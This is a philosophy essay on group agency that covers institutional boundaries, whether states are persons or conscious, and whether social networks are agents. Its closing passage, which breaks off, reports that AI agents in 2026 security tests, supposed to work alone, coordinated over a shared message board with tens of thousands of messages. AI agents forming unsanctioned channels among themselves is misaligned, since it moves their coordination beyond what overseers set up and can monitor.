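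This explains the disagreement over the parcel firm. We should use the legal boundary to work out who will pay for a window that a driver broke, but include the supplier's engineers to predict how late parcels will be after a software fault. We also need to choose a level before we can answer "What does the company believe?" The depot may consider a delivery target impossible while the company is committed to it, which is a contradiction only if we treat them as one agent.

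In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that work of this kind mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. They call the original statistical tool a "Pearl blanket". It is part of a scientist's model, and nobody who uses it to simplify a calculation thinks it corresponds to a surface in the world. They use "Friston blanket", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, for a supposedly real boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

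One example is Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, in which a blob of particles seems to develop something like a cell membrane. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and identified the Markov blanket from them. He counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exert Newtonian forces on one another. A different choice of inside would have produced a different blanket, so someone has to decide roughly where the agent is before using the method to find its edge.

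Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can activate the same neurons in the spine. By Pearl's definition, a variable's blanket includes its direct causes, direct effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket around the patient's command therefore includes the doctor's hammer.

The same thing happens to the parcel firm if we record deliveries but not orders. A parcel arrives only if the office sends it and someone is at home. If it didn't arrive and we learn the customer was in all day, we will suspect the office never sent it. The customer's whereabouts are then evidence about the office, so they belong in the office's blanket, though nobody would call them part of the firm's surface.

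Bruineberg and his co-authors also find Ramstead and colleagues inconsistent. *Multiscale integration* describes Markov blankets in one passage as a result of a system's own dynamics, but in another it refers to "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*. If researchers can place blankets wherever they like, the blankets are useful tools but don't settle where a system ends.

In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that there is only one kind of blanket, which has different properties in different mathematical settings. Similarly, 1 and 2 are the same numbers among the natural numbers and the reals, though there are no natural numbers between them and infinitely many reals. He also says the theory doesn't require anyone to believe models are literally true. Researchers build models of boundaries and improve them by checking how well they fit the evidence.

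The first reply doesn't meet the objection, which is about what can be proved from blankets, not whether they share a definition. The second gives up much of what Bruineberg and colleagues were attacking. In 2019, Ramstead and his co-authors had called their claims about boundaries "ontological", meaning claims about what exists. If a blanket is only part of a useful model, then finding one around a company doesn't show that the company is an agent.

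Other replies try to keep more of the Markov blanket idea. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to slide from using blankets as a tool to making claims about reality, but see a continuum between the two. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a different critic, who argued that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have no blanket. According to this reply, essentially all systems with enough dimensions have one. The blanket may be "soft", meaning not completely sealed, which could allow for a system that keeps replacing its material. A company that replaces its staff is such a system. But if nearly everything has a soft blanket, having one can't distinguish a company from a crowd.

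In one of the 35 commentaries published with *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Wanja Wiese argues that most philosophical claims in this tradition don't depend on Markov blankets. They assume a boundary between a system and its environment, as functionalism does, rather than derive it. A defender of group agency could also assume a boundary, starting from a company's rules about who decides what.

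Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl raise a problem that is particularly serious for institutions. Suppose a friend hands you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box, but in nothing you currently sense or do. The inside and outside therefore share information that the present blanket lacks, so the formula fails. The three propose using the whole history of what has gone in and out. If a company signed a contract with a customer last year and each still holds a copy, the company's blanket would have to include last year's correspondence. In their response to the commentators, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues still criticise the "indiscriminate use" of blankets.

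### Boundaries that form through interaction

So far, we have taken the people and the links between them as given and asked where to draw a boundary. Veitas and Weinbaum think it is more informative to ask how the boundary came to exist. They follow the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that an individual and its surroundings come into being together, so neither can be understood without the other. They also draw on the computer scientist John Holland, who argued that boundaries and the signals that cross them evolve together. When a new species appears, others can interact with it in new ways and may adapt to it. One of Holland's examples is an orchid in Madagascar and the moth that pollinates it, each finely adapted to the other.

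The parcel firm might have begun with two friends who delivered goods for shops in their street. They used a family van and one bank account, and nothing separated the business from the friendship. As more shops asked for help, the friends printed an order form. The form was a new signal that somebody had to handle, which created an office that shops could contact instead of a person. Shops began packing in time for the afternoon collection, and some people started to make a living by driving for the firm. The firm's growth shaped its present customers and drivers as much as it shaped the firm itself.

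Veitas and Weinbaum hold that people can see the same boundary of an institution from outside or inside. A customer first sees a company as a single thing and may later discover that it consists of planners, drivers and software. Veitas and Weinbaum call this outside view "Society of Mind", after a book by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An employee first sees individual colleagues and comes to see that together they behave as one thing. This is the inside view, or "Mind of Society".

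The drivers seem to be an exception. A customer who opens the door to a driver in the firm's uniform thinks she is dealing with the firm, while the driver may think of himself as running his own business. If they end up in court, a judge may have to choose between the two views.

This account doesn't include a procedure for finding the boundary on a given day, but it helps explain why the four tests disagree. The firm acquired a legal boundary when it registered as a company, its authority over drivers grew when it introduced the app, and customers became a source of information from the first order. These boundaries developed separately and need not coincide.

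### Units that carry information about their own future

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) propose a procedure for finding individuals without knowing in advance what kind to expect. Their idea is that an individual, unlike an arbitrary collection of things, carries information from its past into its future. In their account, individuality can come in degrees and individuals can contain other individuals. They expect the procedure to identify some individuals at the level of societies.

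Let S be the state of the candidate system now, S′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. I(X; Y) is the information that X and Y share, and I(X; Y | Z) is what they still share once Z is known. Krakauer and his co-authors use three main measures:

- **A\* = I(S′; S)** is how much the system's present state says about its next one.
- **nC = I(S′; E | S)** is how much the environment adds to that. If it adds nothing, the system is informationally closed.
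- **A = I(S′; S | E)** is how much the system adds for someone who already knows the environment.

Suppose we want to predict which of a company's many depots will run a night shift tonight, and half of them ran one yesterday. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| What decides tonight's shift | A\* | nC | A |
|---|---|---|---|
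| Each depot repeats what it did yesterday, whatever customers want | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each depot does what its customers asked for, which has no connection with yesterday's shift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each depot switches if its customers complained, as half of them did at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Depots repeat yesterday's shift, which always matched what customers wanted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, as with the clerks' cards, neither yesterday's shift nor the complaints predict anything on their own. In the last row, the depot and its customers predict tonight's shift equally well, and the difference between A\* and A is one bit. Krakauer and his co-authors think this difference may suit communities of organisms best. But we can't tell from the numbers whether the depot adapted to its customers or they adapted to the depot.

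To find a boundary, researchers start with a few variables and add others. If A\* rises and nC falls, they have probably captured more of the individual. They need both measures because A\* never falls when variables are added. Adding the church clock across the road would raise the parcel firm's A\*, since a clock's present state predicts its future very well, but it would leave nC unchanged.

Even with both measures, the procedure can draw the boundary too widely. Suppose the firm's only customer is a supermarket that alternates between two weeks of heavy orders and two weeks of light ones. If we record only how busy the firm is, we can't use this week to predict the next, because a busy week is followed by another busy one as often as by a quiet one. A\* is therefore zero and nC is one bit. If we also record the supermarket's position in its cycle, A\* rises to two bits and nC falls to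 zero, so the procedure counts the supermarket as part of the firm.

Krakauer and colleagues could answer that the firm and the supermarket together are more of an individual than the firm alone. That may be useful to know about a business with one customer. But it doesn't follow that the two hold a joint view about anything, and they may be in a bitter dispute over prices.

Two franchise shops that follow the same manual may be in identical states, so their contents alone can't show whether they are one unit or two. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) addresses this problem for exact copies of patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. It separates individuals by intervening and measuring what information the results share. Similarly, a researcher could change the prices in one shop and see whether they changed in the other.

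### What one would have to record about a ministry

No study described here has drawn such a boundary around a working ministry. A transport ministry might employ policy staff, pay contractors to run its licensing computers and rely on a road safety agency that is a separate body in law. Each test would need different records:

| Boundary | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Statutes, delegated powers, contracts and court rulings | The agency may carry out the ministry's policy in its own name |
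| Economic | The cost of each task when staff do it and when contractors do, including supervision | Ministers may keep a task in-house for political reasons |
| Authority | Who instructs or overrules whom, and who complies | Organisation charts leave out informal influence |
| Markov blanket | Dated records of what comes in and goes out, internal plans and outside conditions | Private calls and messages |
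| Interaction | How offices, tasks and channels of communication arose | The history may fit several boundaries |
| Prediction of its own future | The same measurements at regular intervals over many years | Reorganisations change what there is to measure |

The amount of data needed is also a problem. Suppose we describe everything that crosses the ministry's boundary each week with just ten yes-or-no variables, which have 1,024 possible combinations. To observe each combination 20 times, we would need 20,480 weeks, or almost 400 years, even if they all came up equally often. Taking the previous week into account would raise the number of combinations to more than a million. Researchers could use less data by assuming that most variables don't affect one another, but then the boundary they found would depend partly on that assumption. A ministry also changes when a new government takes office,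 so records from different decades may not describe the same system.

Interruptions may reveal more about where an institution ends than long records do. Suppose a ministry uses a contractor's computers to help decide who qualifies for a licence, and the computers fail for a week. If officials can still make the decisions, though more slowly, the contractor supplies equipment. If nobody at the ministry can work out what the rules require until the system comes back, the ministry has been making part of its decisions on the contractor's machines.

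## Nation states and the question of consciousness

A state is made up of many organisations, but people often talk about it as a single actor that objects, threatens or wants a deal. Most theories of international relations also treat states this way, assuming that each has a lasting identity, beliefs about its surroundings, consistent preferences and the ability to choose rationally. Theorists can then work out what such an actor would do without studying the individuals within the state. For example, they can say that two neighbouring states are both buying tanks because each fears the other's.

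Wendt (2004) observes in *The state as person in international theory* that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else describe states as persons. But when asked whether states really are persons, most say that states only behave as if they were, and that talk of what a state does is shorthand for what officials and citizens do. Robert Gilpin, a leading theorist of power politics, wrote that "the state does not really exist".

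### Persons or shorthand?

Alexander Wendt thinks that states really are persons in at least one sense, because they have intentions. He doesn't mean legal personhood, which depends on what a society recognises. Medieval European courts put animals on trial, so an animal could be a person in law without understanding what that meant.

Wendt borrows an argument from the philosophy of science. Nobody can see atoms with the naked eye, but theories about them work so well that it would be a miracle if atoms did not exist. Theories that attribute intentions to states also work, so he infers that the intentions are real. However, a false theory can predict well for a long time, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. Theories about states may instead work because treating a state as a person roughly describes the intentions of its officials.

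Wendt therefore argues that we can't reduce a state's intentions to those of individuals. He opposes the view, which he attributes to Bratman, that a group intends something when some or all of its members intend it and know that the others do too.

A treaty provides a good test. Suppose that in 1975 a country called Northland promised to release river water to its neighbour every summer. Everyone who negotiated the treaty has since died, and Northland's present ministers and voters all wish their country had never signed it. A change of government doesn't cancel a treaty, so engineers still open the dams each June.

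If a state's intentions are those that its present members share, Northland doesn't intend to release the water. Wendt has several replies that apply here. People may carry out a policy they dislike to avoid conflict or because the group's rules require it. A group's intentions can survive the replacement of every member. No one person can keep a treaty, so it is hard to see how the intention to keep it could belong to any one official.

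But a better version of the opposing view doesn't need shared intentions. On Ludwig's account of acting through representatives, the negotiators had the authority to commit the country, and later officials accepted roles that include honouring such commitments. A foreign ministry lawyer reads the treaty and tells the water ministry what it requires, and an engineer opens the gates. This explains the release of the water at least as well as attributing an intention to Northland does.

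How long the promise has lasted doesn't settle the question either. Trustees may follow a will for a century, but nobody concludes that the person who wrote it still wants anything. If every copy of the treaty had been filed away and forgotten, it would still legally bind Northland but would no longer influence what the country did.

The state's behaviour when circumstances change is better evidence. Suppose that Northland rejects a new canal because it would leave too little water for June, and offers its neighbour electricity instead of water during a drought. The promise then works like a person's intention, ruling out conflicting plans and prompting a search for other ways to achieve the same end. If successive governments with quite different members all behave like this, describing the state as an agent captures a pattern that an account of each official would obscure. Rupert could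 reply, as he does about Microsoft, that the pattern is just the combined result of many individuals' thoughts and actions, so the treaty refutes only the simplest version of the shorthand view, not the best one.

Real states may also be less coherent than this. Northland's farm ministry, for example, might be paying farmers to take water from the river upstream of the dams. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect.

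### Wendt's limit

For Wendt, a person in the full sense is also a conscious, living organism. He thinks states come close to being organisms, since they are organised, keep themselves going and decide which outside information matters to them. But they don't reproduce genetically, and their citizens can outlive them. He therefore classes states as superorganisms, like beehives.

Wendt argues that if everything is ultimately physical, as physicalism holds, states can't be conscious. When people call a state angry, its citizens feel the anger on its behalf because they share a story about who "we" are. Those feelings are spread over many people, whereas one person's experience is generally unified. An organism has a body on which consciousness could depend, but Wendt thinks a state is held together by shared thoughts rather than anything physical.

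The last step is hard to accept. If everything is physical, so are thoughts, and a state has physical parts such as people, buildings and cables. Wendt may be right that these parts aren't organised in the way consciousness requires, but that doesn't follow from physicalism alone.

### From rabbits to the United States

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the same assumption, which he calls materialism, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The argument of Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, runs roughly as follows:

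1. Rabbits are conscious, since their bodies and brains are a lot like ours.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious even if they were built very differently. To deny this would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
3. Some of these aliens could have parts that are spread out in space.
4. If rabbits are conscious, a spread-out being doesn't have to be clever to be conscious.
5. The United States is a spread-out being with the features that materialists usually think make brains conscious.
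6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

He supports the third premise with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" are as intelligent as people, but most of their thinking takes place in a thousand tentacles that communicate by light. They can detach the tentacles and send them across the sea while still thinking as one animal. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths but have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Antheads hold jobs, marry and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows who Shakespeare was.

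The argument depends most on its fifth premise. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, since it has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 1,000 connections each. The United States had about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1 in 300 of those cells is responding to something that other people have done or made, that also gives 10¹⁴ connections. But this estimate counts the same information repeatedly, as when a million people watch the same film. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download presumably isn't conscious. The information must also help the system to pursue goals, and perhaps to monitor itself.

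He thinks the United States does both. Its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it, its Census Bureau counts its population, and its State Department announces its positions. Unlike a hamster, it also watches for dangerous asteroids.

These examples leave it unclear how much the country contributes beyond what its people do. The army avoids the mountain because soldiers can see it. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. Few people would credit an anthead with a third mind if two intelligent creatures sat in its hump and ran it by talking to each other. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come largely from one part of its brain, which then passes on the result. He adds that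 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two. Chalmers's suggestion therefore needs more work, but it remains the most promising way to resist the fifth premise.

One could reject an earlier premise instead. Requiring language for consciousness would exclude rabbits, but also human babies, and it might not exclude the United States, which issues statements. Requiring neurons would exclude the aliens, but someone would then have to explain why neurons are special. Andy Clark suggested that consciousness requires very fast, synchronised activity of a kind found in brains. Schwitzgebel answers that we wouldn't deny consciousness to aliens who behaved like us merely because their thoughts took hours to cross their bodies.

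He leaves open whether the United States is conscious. He says his argument may be a reason to believe it is, a challenge to materialists to find a standard that excludes it, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind, and "perhaps to some extent all three". He also thinks nobody should be highly confident of materialism, so a reader who can't believe that the United States is conscious can treat the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

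### Kammerer's way of blocking the argument

A materialist could rule that no conscious being has conscious parts, as Hilary Putnam did to avoid saying that a swarm of bees feels pain. But this rule implies that if tiny conscious creatures entered someone's brain and did the work of her neurons, she would lose consciousness while continuing to talk and act as before.

The French philosopher François Kammerer looks for a more careful rule. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes one that would exclude the United States but allow for many stranger beings. In simplified form, a whole is not conscious if two things are true:

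- At least one of its parts does a job that requires the part to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
- Without such a part, the whole would no longer have the organisation that makes it seem conscious.

A diplomat who states America's position on Iran has to think about America, and the country couldn't act as it does without people who do that sort of work. The rule therefore implies that America isn't conscious. It allows the anthead and the woman to be conscious, because the insects don't have to think about the anthead and the tiny creatures in the woman's brain don't have to think about her. The rule also sensibly implies that a car and its driver don't form a second conscious being.

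Schwitzgebel (2016) makes three objections in his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* His main one is that the rule still allows some groups of people to be conscious. It might even allow the United States to be conscious. By "the United States" he means a physical thing made up of people and perhaps their computers and roads, and it isn't clear that diplomats are thinking about this thing when they think about America.

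Another objection concerns an imaginary man called Leo, who processes video of part of the sea floor for a conscious group. He does not know about the group on Monday, and when he learns about it on Tuesday he carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he feels an obligation to the group. His thought about the group now seems necessary for his work, so the rule implies that the group stops seeing that part of the sea floor until he feels better on Thursday, even though the group behaves identically all week.

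Kammerer could say that Leo's job never required the thought, since he did it without it on Monday. But Schwitzgebel replies that a strict reading of "requires" may make the rule impossible to apply. Kammerer accepts that something can play a complicated role without being conscious, so unconscious substitutes might be able to do the diplomats' jobs as well.

The last objection is that the rule lacks an independent justification. Kammerer defends it by saying that we shouldn't call something conscious if the mental states of other beings already explain its behaviour. If this is part of a general preference for explaining things by their parts, it also casts doubt on human minds, because cells might explain what people do. If it applies only to explanations in terms of minds, Schwitzgebel finds it arbitrary. He also points out that the group explanation is sometimes simpler. Saying that an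 army landed at a particular place because it had the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than setting out the motives of every general and private.

This objection seems weaker than the one about Leo, because Rupert's reason for removing only duplicate thinkers would justify the same restriction here. The Leo case is harder to answer because it makes a group's experience depend on a private change in one member that doesn't affect anything the group does.

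### Awareness without experience

Christian List accepts that states are agents but doubts that they feel anything. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) separates two meanings of "conscious". The first, which he calls awareness, is having information available for reasoning and reporting. List thinks groups literally have this. In his examples, the FBI can be aware of a clue, and his university more or less goes to sleep in the holidays but wakes up if the press uncovers a scandal. The second meaning is experience, such as the look of a ripe tomato or the feeling of a headache.

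Whether a state has experience depends on what connects experience with the way a system works. List considers several proposals, and their consequences for a state differ widely:

| What experience depends on | Could a state have it? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any agency or thinking | Yes | Thermostats might have it too |
| Thinking above some level of complexity | Perhaps | The level is arbitrary |
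| Thoughts about one's own mental states | Yes, if suitably organised | Excludes many animals |
| A living brain like a mammal's | No | Doesn't separate waking from coma |
| Synchronised brain activity | No | Also occurs in seizures that cause unconsciousness |
| Any processing of information | Yes | Makes consciousness almost universal |
| A central exchange that shares information widely, as in Baars's theory | In principle | May explain only awareness |
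| Highly integrated information | Probably not | The theory is controversial |

List bases his own tentative answer on the last proposal, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Its basic idea is that a conscious system does something as a whole that its parts don't do separately. Suppose two ministries each choose weekly between a strict policy and a lenient one, and last week's choices were independent and equally likely to go either way. If each ministry repeats its own choice, last week's two choices give us two bits of information about this week's. We get the same two bits by studying each ministry alone, so on a simplified measure the pair has no integration. If each ministry instead copies the other's last choice, its own last choice doesn't help us predict its next one, but the two ministries' last choices together still give us two bits, so the pair has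 two bits of integration on the same measure.

So groups can integrate information, but Tononi adds that when one integrated system contains another, only the most integrated one is conscious. Neurons constantly affect one another, while citizens mostly exchange words and documents. If each brain is more integrated than the state, the citizens have experiences and the state has none. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

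List's conclusion depends heavily on Tononi's added rule. Without it, a state with a little integration might have a little consciousness, since Tononi allows even a light sensor a tiny amount. The rule also has odd consequences, as Schwitzgebel shows by imagining an election with so many questions on the ballot that the electorate becomes almost as integrated as a voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make the electorate more integrated than the brain, and every voter would lose consciousness while continuing to walk and talk normally.

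In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer (2021) thinks List dismisses group consciousness too quickly. Kramer argues that groups can, at least in principle, integrate information in the way consciousness may require, but that a group's experience would probably be very different from its members'.

In *What's It Like to Be a State?* (2021), the international relations scholar Adam Lerner argues for state consciousness, against the usual view in his field. Anyone who agrees has to answer Wendt's point that the feelings people attribute to a state are spread over its citizens. National grief after an attack, for example, could be millions of separate griefs with a common cause. If a state responded as one in ways that those separate feelings didn't explain, that would be evidence that the state as a whole has something like an emotion. By List's distinction, however, this would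 only show how the state works, and a further argument would have to connect that with experience.

### What people say about group minds

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems natural or absurd, and psychologists have tested what other people find natural. *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (Malle, 2010) reviews experiments in which O'Laughlin and Malle asked participants to explain actions as if a friend had asked about them. Some participants might explain why Nina used drugs, and others why the high school seniors did. The researchers then sorted the explanations of deliberate actions into those that gave the agent's reasons, meaning what the agent believed or wanted, and those that gave background causes such as personality or upbringing.

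| Share of explanations that gave reasons | Individuals | Collections of people acting separately | Groups acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 71% | 56% | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 71% | 62% | 81% |
| Study 3 | 66% | 46% | 86% |

Participants gave reasons most often when explaining the behavior of groups that acted together. Malle suggests people may see such groups as "hyperagents", perhaps because a group's deliberation is easy to picture and its members have had to overcome their differences.

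Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about companies from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences in which a company decided, wanted or believed something averaged between 5 and 7, while those in which it felt great joy, a sudden urge or excruciating pain averaged between 2 and 5. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think groups lack experience. But their participants found it natural to say that a company was upset about a court ruling, though not that it was "feeling upset".

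Later results were less clear. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found no such difference between being upset and feeling upset, and average ratings for both were near the middle of the scale. Adam Arico found a modest gap between groups (4.5) and individuals (5.6). A study by Huebner and two colleagues, which List cites, suggests that people's reluctance to attribute experience to groups varies between cultures.

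Low ratings may also reflect unfamiliar wording. Knobe and Prinz searched the internet and found thousands of phrases like "Microsoft decides" but almost none like "Microsoft feels angry". States would make a useful comparison, because people often call countries angry or humiliated. If familiarity explains the ratings, sentences about feelings should sound more natural for a country than for a company.

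Malle thinks the findings count against scholars who call group intentions mere metaphors. In pilot studies by Arico and colleagues, people rated whether the statement that some corporations want lower taxes was figuratively or literally true. The average rating was 6.1, where 7 meant literally true. Malle argues that intention is an everyday concept, so a scholar who says that everyone misapplies it is probably talking about a different concept.

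If ordinary speakers apply "intends" to groups as readily as to people, having a brain probably isn't part of the word's meaning. But we can't conclude from the ratings that a particular state meets the conditions for having intentions. "The sun is rising" also sounds natural, but that isn't evidence that the sun moves round the Earth.

Intuitions are even weaker evidence about experience, since nobody can check whether a country feels anything. Schwitzgebel gives little weight to how absurd a conscious United States seems, but he also relies on intuitions about imaginary aliens. The case that rabbits are conscious is stronger because it rests on their similarity to us, and the United States is much less like us than a rabbit is.

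### Thinking without feeling

A state could be a cognitive agent without being conscious. Northland, for example, could meet the conditions for agency if its treaty guides its plans and its officials correct those plans when the river changes. Neither condition requires experience. Only someone who thinks that all genuine thought is conscious, or must belong to a conscious being, has to deny this possibility.

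People who accept such an agent have different things to explain. Those who define belief by its role, such as List, have to say why filling the right role is enough for belief but not for pain. List's answer is that experience is something over and above any role. A functionalist who also defines pain by its role can't give this answer, and has to find a part of the role that nation states don't fill. For example, an invasion may damage a state and prompt it to defend itself, but the state doesn't wince or moan. Whether that matters depends on how much human detail the definition of pain includes, and Schwitzgebel's aliens are a problem for anyone who includes a lot. Veitas and Weinbaum don't need to say anything about experience, because a thermostat also meets their standard.

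Schwitzgebel argues that individualists face the problem too. Many philosophers think that brain processes explain everything a person does, and few of them conclude that people aren't conscious. Likewise, explaining everything the United States does by the actions of Americans would not prove that the country lacks experience. Rupert's argument doesn't cover consciousness, so an individualist who wants to rule out a conscious nation state needs a further principle, such as Kammerer's or Tononi's.

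If a state is conscious, then dissolving it, even peacefully and with the consent of all its citizens, might harm the state itself. Schwitzgebel asks whether a conscious country or company would have rights, and says that he doesn't know.

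## Social networks and groups of AI agents

Veitas and Weinbaum count social networks as cognitive agents, alongside government agencies and nation states, although nobody speaks for a network's users the way a government can speak for a state. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, treats a statement such as "teenagers like Facebook" as a summary of what many individuals like, not as a claim about a group agent.

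Whether Facebook is an agent depends partly on whether "Facebook" means the company, the software it runs or the people who post there. The company is as good a candidate for agency as any other large firm. The software is also a candidate, if the standard is low. If it estimates how likely each user is to click on each post and puts the likeliest at the top, it represents its users, works towards a target and acts by selecting what they see. This makes it at least as much of an agent as a thermostat, although engineers set its target and can change it. It is harder to decide whether the users collectively form an agent.

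| | Representations | Goals | Way to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Forecasts, reports and board decisions | Profit, and whatever else the board adopts | Staff, contracts and software |
| Ranking software | Estimates of what each user will click | The target its engineers set | Choosing what each user sees |
| Web of users | Totals, trends and shared beliefs | The users' own, unless they organise | Many separate posts and purchases |

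### Markets and electorates

List distinguishes three meanings of a group's attitude. An aggregate attitude summarises what the members think, as an opinion poll does. A common attitude is one that all the members hold, where each believes that the others hold it, each believes that the others believe this, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the group itself and guides what it does, so it is the only one of the three that requires the group to be an agent.

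His example of an aggregate attitude is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, which shows how much the users of a website can do together without forming an agent. Before the 2012 American election, traders could buy a bet that paid one dollar if the Democratic candidate won and nothing otherwise. A trader who gave Barack Obama a 60 per cent chance, and cared only about her expected winnings, would pay up to 60 cents for it. The price can therefore be read as the market's degree of confidence in Obama. It moved a good deal between January 2011 and the election, falling, for example, when people thought Obama had lost the first televised debate to Mitt Romney. For most of the campaign, though, it stayed above the price of the Republican bet.

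Trading even tends to keep the market's opinions consistent. Suppose a bet on Obama costs 60 cents and a bet against him costs 35. A trader who buys both pays 95 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. As others do the same, the prices rise until they add up to a dollar. Trading has the same effect on the prices of related bets. If a bet that both Obama wins and Apple shares rise costs more than a bet that Obama wins, traders can profit by selling the first and buying the second.

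List calls this consistency a by-product of market incentives. That seems a weak reason for excluding the market, since a finance director who points out a conflict between a board's plans may also be doing it for the money. A better reason is that the market doesn't act on its forecasts. A company that expects demand to fall may order fewer parts. When Obama's price fell, donors and journalists could respond, but the market neither helped him nor prepared for his defeat. Traders who spot a wrong price push it back, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature, so one could say that the market aims to be accurate. But traders also bet on what other traders believe, and in a bubble this pushes the price further from the evidence.

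An electorate acts, because its votes fill offices, but nothing keeps its decisions consistent. On the same day, voters may elect a president who promises to cut taxes and a legislature that promises to raise them, and nobody can ask the electorate which it meant. The state has to reconcile the two, so the electorate is better described as part of how a state decides than as an agent in its own right.

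### What the two sides require

Veitas and Weinbaum require only that an agent select which events matter and how to respond. Individual users of a social network clearly do this when they share an article, since they choose what to pass on and to whom, perhaps to gain trust or invite advice. Users who respond to something together form a coalition, which becomes an agent if it keeps re-forming. Two coalitions in one network may work against each other, which is not a fault under the theory because Veitas and Weinbaum value variety.

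The two sides disagree about what makes many agents into one, not about how clever an agent has to be, since both allow that a thermostat may be an agent of a trivial sort. List puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a group is an agent. We know that people in general are agents, so when someone behaves irrationally we usually treat it as a lapse. But if a group's behaviour makes no sense as the pursuit of goals in light of beliefs, the group is probably not an agent. List's example is a stampede, which is a by-product of how individuals react to one another, and thousands of users insulting the same stranger look much like one.

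For List and Pettit, a group needs some method of keeping its judgements consistent before it can have any of its own, and most networks have no such method. The Iowa market shows that, on their account, having one is not enough to make a group an agent, because the group must also act on its judgements.

*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), by the same two researchers as the theory of coalitions, gives another reason to be cautious about treating whole networks as agents. It looks for boundaries around agents whose states have become more closely correlated with one another than with their surroundings, and treats such a boundary as necessary but not sufficient for a new individual. Most pairs of users in a network of millions hardly affect each other, so on this theory a cluster of a few hundred fans who influence one another through daily replies is a better candidate than the whole network.

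In *Social systems*, Lenartowicz, Weinbaum and Braathen call social organisations "concrete, non-metaphorical, cognitive agents". They start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that social systems consist of communications. A network's parts would then be its messages rather than its users. An online feud can outlast the people who began it, which fits this view. But messages change nothing outside the network until someone reads them and acts, and it is hard to see what goal a feud has beyond those of the people who keep it going.

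### What would count as a goal of the network?

Ranking software can make a social network look as if it wants something. Suppose 5 per cent of the posts that users see are angry, and users are three times as likely to click on an angry post as on a calm one. If the software then shows each kind of post in proportion to the clicks it got in the previous round, the angry share rises from 5 per cent to about 14, then 32, then 59, even though no user wanted this or changed their habits. The network's apparent pursuit of outrage would disappear if engineers stopped ranking by clicks. If anything is seeking clicks, it is the software, or the company that chose the ranking rule.

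Users who see many angry posts may also misjudge one another. List describes cases in which people wrongly believe that others share an attitude. One survey suggested that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Users might likewise conclude that everyone else is furious and write angry posts to fit in. The network would then behave as if it had an attitude that hardly any of its users held. The workers' company that bought a guard against its owners' wishes also departed from its members' views, but it did so by a procedure they had accepted. A gap between a group's apparent views and its members' views is therefore not enough to show that the group is an agent.

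Users can also coordinate deliberately, but each needs to know that others will join in, and public promises help. List cites research by Gerry Mackie on the campaign against footbinding in China, in which parents publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A post with thousands of signatures can do the same for a boycott. But the boycott is then a goal that the users share, and it can succeed without the network having a goal of its own.

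Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by interfering with the network:

| Change | Sum of individual aims | Effect of the ranking | Goal of an organised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank posts differently | Pattern mostly continues | Pattern fades | Members find another way to reach one another |
| Replace most of the users | Pattern changes if newcomers want other things | Pattern continues if newcomers click on the same things | Newcomers take over existing roles |
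| Block the usual method | Each user gives up or improvises | Software promotes whatever still gets clicks | The group adopts a new plan and members follow it |

A campaign with organisers, a budget and a way of settling arguments might behave as the last column describes. The agent would then be the campaign, which uses the network as it might use the post. Wikipedia, one of Veitas and Weinbaum's examples, is harder to classify. Its editors have rules for handling disputes and contradictions, which makes it more like an organisation than most websites are, but many of them work on whatever interests them.

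### A message board run by its users, all of them software

In 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents that were supposed to work alone began using a shared message board. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) calls what these agents formed "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board, and says its properties establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

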